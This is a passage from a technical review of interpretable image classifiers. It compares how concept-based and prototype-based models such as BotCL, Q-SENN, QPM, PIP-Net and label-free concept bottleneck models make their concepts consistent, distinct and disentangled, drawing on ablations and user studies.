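| random scribbles | 12% | 21% | 16% | 20% |

People could usually find a meaning in BotCL's concepts, and on birds they agreed on that meaning nearly as often as they did for hand-marked regions. The evidence that different concepts had different meanings is weaker. The descriptions of different bird concepts had an overlap score of 0.549 for BotCL, closer to the score for random scribbles (0.574) than to the score for hand-marked regions (0.512).

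No group saw concepts from a version of BotCL without the consistency or distinctiveness loss. The study therefore supports the design as a whole but doesn't show whether any one criterion was responsible for its success.

### Few concepts, shared between classes

Q-SENN restricts the predictor more than the concepts. Norrenbrock and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. They train an ordinary network with a diversity loss, which penalises concepts that respond strongly at the same place in an image.
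2. They keep 50 of its 2,048 internal features as concepts.
3. They calculate weights between concepts and classes, keep only the largest ones (an average of five per class), and round each to the same positive or negative value.
4. They retrain the network with these weights fixed, then repeat the last two steps several times.

The rounded weights affect the activations indirectly. If "striped chest" has the same weight for a dozen sparrows, a stronger activation raises all twelve scores equally and cannot help tell the sparrows apart. Varying the activation's strength is therefore of little use to the network. Many activations end up in two clusters, one for "present" and one for "absent", although no fixed limit forces them to.

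The ablations on CUB show what the rounding and the repeated training each contribute:

| Version | Accuracy | Concepts with two clusters | Diversity | Alignment with bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full Q-SENN | 85.9% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 2.2 |
| without rounded weights | 85.4% | 53.2% | 64.4% | 3.1 |
| without repeated training | 85.9% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 1.7 |

Diversity is 20% if the five most important concepts for a class all respond at the same place, and 100% if they respond at five different places. Alignment measures how much a concept's activation rises when its best-matching human attribute is present, relative to the concept's average activation.

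Rounding the weights made the concepts more nearly binary and more diverse, but it reduced their alignment with human attributes. Repeating the training improved alignment but reduced the number of two-cluster concepts. In these tests, the version with the most nearly binary concepts matched human attributes least well.

However, the alignment score exaggerates some differences because it favours rare concepts. A perfect detector scores 2 for an attribute that half the birds have and 10 for one that a tenth have. Without rounding, the predictions also depended more on a single concept, which suggests that the concepts were more specific to individual species and therefore rarer. Their rarity may explain part of the higher alignment.

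On a version of CUB in which the backgrounds mislead the network, Q-SENN was 67.3% accurate, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary network. Q-SENN without rounded weights did slightly better, at 70.0%, so the near-binary concepts do not explain this advantage. Norrenbrock and colleagues say that measuring interpretability for humans would still require experiments with people.

### Diverse concepts with several meanings

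*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) restricts the weights to 0 or 1 and gives every class exactly five concepts. It assigns the concepts by solving an optimisation problem that rewards concepts for correlating with their assigned classes and penalises selecting two concepts that correlate with the same classes. Users can then compare classes directly. In one example, the model distinguishes a Rottweiler from a Doberman only by the head.

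The total number of concepts must be smaller than the number of classes, so that classes share concepts. Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that a concept connected to a single class can become a detector for that class. An explanation based on it would amount to "this is a Doberman because it looks like a Doberman". *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the same method to a large pretrained image network.

Sharing concepts between classes creates a different problem. The weights of 1 require a concept to respond to all its assigned classes, but not to the same feature in each. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, November 2026) trained QPM on photographs of birds and cars together and found that some concepts responded to a feature of certain birds and an unrelated feature of certain cars. It found similar mixing in networks trained on ordinary datasets, including ImageNet.

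MonoQPM splits such concepts after training. For each image that activates a concept, it records which neurons in the network are on, reduces this pattern to a single number, and then looks for clusters among the numbers. Each cluster becomes a new concept, which the model assigns only to the classes that show it. This separated birds from cars perfectly in every mixed concept, without using bird or car labels.

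The split also improved the predictions. When the models listed possible classes for each ImageNet image, with a guarantee that the list would contain the right class 88% of the time, MonoQPM's lists were 66% as long as QPM's. A concept that responds to both gulls and car parts raises the scores of gulls in images of cars, and separating the two meanings prevents this.

The result shows that a model's concepts can be few, diverse and nearly binary while some of them still have several unrelated meanings. However, birds and cars are an easy case, and a shorter list does not show that people understand the new concepts.

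### Whole parts or separate properties

Similarity to examples and disentanglement can require different concepts. For example, a prototype might represent a brown, striped chest. Its examples look alike, and a person would probably recognise them as sparrow chests. But the prototype is not disentangled, because its activation depends on colour, pattern and body part together. A disentangled model would have one concept for "brown" and another for "striped". The examples of each might include wings, tails and chests, so they would look less alike, and PIP-Net's purity score would be lower because they show different body parts.

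The losses that keep concepts distinct can favour concepts for whole parts over separate concepts for a part's colour and pattern. BotCL represents a concept by the average features of the region where it appears. If "brown" and "striped" both highlight the same chest, their features are identical, and the distinctiveness loss penalises the pair as much as possible. Q-SENN's diversity loss similarly penalises two concepts that respond at the same place.

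Using separate concepts reduces the number needed, but can leave it unclear which part has which property. Suppose birds come in six colours and four patterns and have eight visible parts. Describing every possible kind of part takes 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 prototypes, whereas separate properties need only 6 + 4 + 8 = 18 concepts. But if "brown", "striped", "chest" and "wing" are all active, a reader cannot tell whether the chest or the wing has the stripes. The labels in CUB are a compromise because attributes such as "brown wing" and "striped breast" combine one part with one property.

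Another compromise is DisParQ's separation of a concept, such as "wheel", from the attributes of each example. LucidPPN keeps prototypes of parts but analyses the effect of colour separately.

### Range instead of independence

Boundedness and disentanglement can support each other when properties are correlated. In the earlier example, dark wings tended to occur with hooked beaks, and a method that looked for uncorrelated activations learned the sum and the difference of the two properties. A different condition avoids this by requiring only that every combination of values can occur, however rarely. Suppose that a collection of 100 birds contains these combinations:

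| Wing, w | Beak, b | Number of birds | w + b | w − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pale (0) | straight (0) | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| pale (0) | hooked (1) | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| dark (1) | straight (0) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| dark (1) | hooked (1) | 45 | 2 | 0 |

Wing and beak have a correlation of 0.8, while their sum and difference have a correlation of 0. But wing and beak occur in all four possible combinations, whereas a sum of 2 never occurs with a difference of 1 or −1. The new condition therefore selects wing and beak, the pair that people can understand.

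*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) turns this idea into a regulariser. For each pair of activations, it compares the combinations that occur with all the combinations that their separate values would allow. The penalty is based on the Hausdorff distance, which here is the largest distance from a missing combination to the nearest one that occurs. For the 100 birds, this distance is 0 for wing and beak, and 1 for their sum and difference. Adding the penalty to existing methods gave a relative improvement in disentanglement of more than 60% on common benchmarks with correlated factors.

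*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why range can matter more than correlation. It considers networks with nonnegative activations and a penalty on activity. The most efficient network of this kind represents each factor separately if every pair of factors can take all four combinations of their lowest and highest values. For the birds, these combinations are the four rows of the table. The result does not depend on how often each combination occurs.

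The condition is informative only if the factors have limits. If size and darkness follow bell curves, which have no limits, every combination is possible for both the original axes and the rotated ones, so the condition does not distinguish them. Applying a sigmoid to an activation does not solve this, because it bounds the model's output and not the property in the world. The condition also fails if a corner is missing, for instance if no bird with pale wings has a hooked beak. It also relies on rare combinations, which a small set of photographs may not contain.

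### Users who split a prototype

Automatic methods have no access to the distinctions that a particular user cares about. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) introduces YoursProtoP, which collects these distinctions from the user. The method starts with a trained PIP-Net and shows the user the patches that most strongly activate one prototype. If the prototype mixes heads and wings, for example, the user labels each patch as concept A, concept B or something else.

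The program then makes a copy of the prototype and trains the original on the patches for A and the copy on those for B. The loss for a patch is −log of the activation of the prototype it should belong to. PIP-Net's activations for each patch add up to 1, so raising one prototype's activation lowers the other's. This bound helps to separate the concepts. Everything else in the image network stays fixed, so the split is fast enough to do while the user waits.

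Michalski and colleagues tested this with 54 people from the crowdsourcing site Prolific, 18 for each of three datasets. Each participant judged ten prototypes that an algorithm had selected because their patches fell into clearly different groups:

| | Birds | Cars | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| prototypes judged inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| split prototypes judged more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
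| agreement between users on the labels | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| agreement between users and the algorithm | 92% | 78% | 54% |
| average time | 6 min 9 s | 9 min 45 s | 7 min 58 s |

People without special training therefore improved most of these prototypes in a few minutes, at least in their own view. The high share of inconsistent prototypes does not apply to PIP-Net in general, because the algorithm had picked the worst cases. Participants were rating splits they had just made themselves, and no comparison group rated random splits, although dividing almost any mixed set in two might make it look more consistent.

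The importance of human input seems to depend on the dataset. On birds, the algorithm's grouping matched the users' labels 92% of the time, so it could probably have replaced them. On cats and dogs, users agreed with one another only half the time. Michalski and colleagues think these prototypes may have contained more than two concepts. If people really divide the same patches differently, no single regulariser could suit everyone, and each user would need a personal version of the model.

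The researchers also let the algorithm split ten bird prototypes by itself. Purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 while accuracy stayed at 84.3%. But on artificial birds with known parts, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. One of those splits produced a prototype for "red wing and leg" and another for "leg only". Each has consistent examples, but they are still not disentangled because both depend on the leg.

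### Users who remove a prototype

Some prototypes are clear but should not be in the model, such as one that responds to a watermark. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), by several of the researchers who named the three criteria, presents ProtoPDebug, a tool for such cases. Users look at a prototype's matches and click on those that show something irrelevant. The program cuts out the irrelevant region and retrains the network to avoid it. One click can replace corrections to many individual images, but the retraining is slow and may not fully remove the problem.

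Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid retraining the network. A Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform almost equally well on a task. The researchers keep ProtoPNet's image network and prototypes fixed and consider only different weights w in the final layer. Near the best weights w*, the acceptable alternatives are approximately those that satisfy

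½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − ℓ(w*)

where ℓ(w*) is the lowest possible loss, θ is the highest loss the designer will accept, and the matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from w*. Removing a prototype means looking for acceptable weights in which that prototype's weight is 0.

An invented example shows why the other weights must change too. Suppose two similar prototypes each have a weight of 1, and H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Setting the first weight to 0 and leaving the second unchanged raises the loss by 0.5. If the second weight rises to 1.9, the loss increases by only 0.095. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' own models, the method roughly doubled one prototype's weight when another was removed.

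To test the method with users, they added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. The network learned prototypes that responded to the squares, and 31 people from Prolific removed them. The researchers then applied other methods to the same choices:

| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
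| Rashomon set | 2.1 min | −0.5 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 min | +0.8 |
| weights set to 0, no retraining | almost none | −6.4 |
| final layer retrained | 8.4 min | −0.6 |

Participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average and took 33.6 minutes in all. ProtoPDebug's effect on accuracy varied widely between users, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points, so for some users it made the model much less accurate. Retraining the final layer preserved accuracy almost as well as the Rashomon set but did not guarantee that the removed prototypes stayed unused.

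The study shows that people can find and remove an obvious fault. The fault was a bright square, which is much easier to recognise than a twig or a shadow, yet participants varied widely in how many prototypes they removed. The study did not test whether users understood the prototypes that remained.

Donnelly and colleagues, working without medical expertise, also edited a model that classifies skin lesions. Ten of its 21 prototypes either duplicated others or did not focus on the lesion. Removing nine of them raised accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. For the tenth, the program warned that removing it would leave no acceptable model, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The prototype may have contained medically relevant information that non-experts could not see, or the network may have relied on something irrelevant. The warning shows only that the model needs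 the prototype, so a dermatologist would have to look at it to find out which explanation is right.

### Concept labels from vision-language models

Designers can label concepts from the start instead of correcting them afterwards, but expert labels are expensive. Several designs therefore take their labels from a vision-language model, an AI model that relates images to text. LF-CBM uses CLIP to score how well each photograph matches a phrase such as "striped breast". VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, which also marks where in the image it detects the concept.

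*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such designs with a concept bottleneck model trained on human labels, using the same list of concepts for all the models to make the comparison fair. The quality of the automatic labels varied greatly. On CUB, 97% of the concepts that Grounding DINO marked as present were correct, and it found 90% of the concepts in the human labels. On the computer-generated images of Shapes3D, these figures were 18% and 64%.

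The resulting models differed as follows. The task was to recognise a red pill-shaped object in Shapes3D, a celebrity's gender in CelebA and the species in CUB:

| Dataset | Model | Task score | Disentanglement | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3D | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Shapes3D | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | human labels | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
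| CelebA | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| CUB | human labels | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| CUB | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| CUB | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

All three scores range from 0 to 1. To measure leakage, the researchers train one simple classifier on the predicted concepts and another on the true labels. They begin with the concepts least related to the task and add the rest one at a time. Leakage is the first classifier's average advantage over the second, as a fraction of the largest possible advantage.

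LF-CBM performed its tasks about as well as the model with human labels, but its concepts were far less disentangled. On CelebA, for example, the models that used CLIP mixed "goatee", "no beard" and "smiling" with other concepts. VLG-CBM's concepts were well separated only on CUB, where its labels were accurate. Accurate labels therefore seem to provide much of the separation that a disentanglement regulariser is meant to provide, which fits the results for GlanceNets.

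In a correlation analysis added to the journal version, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) found that disentanglement rose with concept accuracy across 75 trained models (rank correlation 0.86), but leakage was related to neither disentanglement nor the oracle impurity score. The 75 models come from five training runs for each of 15 combinations of design and dataset. Runs of the same combination gave almost identical results, so the evidence is closer to 15 data points. Many of the concept accuracies are AUCs well below 0.5, the value for guessing, so their ranking is more useful than their exact values.

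The 2025 version concluded that poor labels can lead to more leakage, depending on the dataset. The journal version repeats this but adds that the results show no direct correlation between label quality and leakage. It also warns that an inaccurate model automatically gets a low leakage score. This probably explains VLG-CBM's low leakage on Shapes3D, since the model could hardly do the task.

Vision-language models can also name concepts that a network has already learned. Norrenbrock and colleagues used CLIP to choose a name for each Q-SENN concept from the 312 bird attributes in CUB. When they ranked the attributes by how closely each followed the concept's activation, CLIP's choice came 43rd on average, compared with about 156th for a random choice. Names chosen this way are informative but often wrong in detail.

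In normal use, a language model often writes the list of concepts too, and some of them cannot be seen in a photograph. Debole and colleagues found bird concepts such as "a loud, melodious song", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse". A model can give each of these an activation between 0 and 1, and the activation may even help to identify the species, but it cannot represent the named property.

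The vision-language models in these tests were small and date from 2021 to 2024, so current ones would probably supply better labels. Better labels could reduce the need for a disentanglement regulariser, but they would not remove leakage, because the models with human labels leaked on all three datasets. Debole and colleagues recommend regularisers to make concept bottleneck models less sensitive to poor labels, and suggest asking people to label the concepts the automatic methods get wrong.
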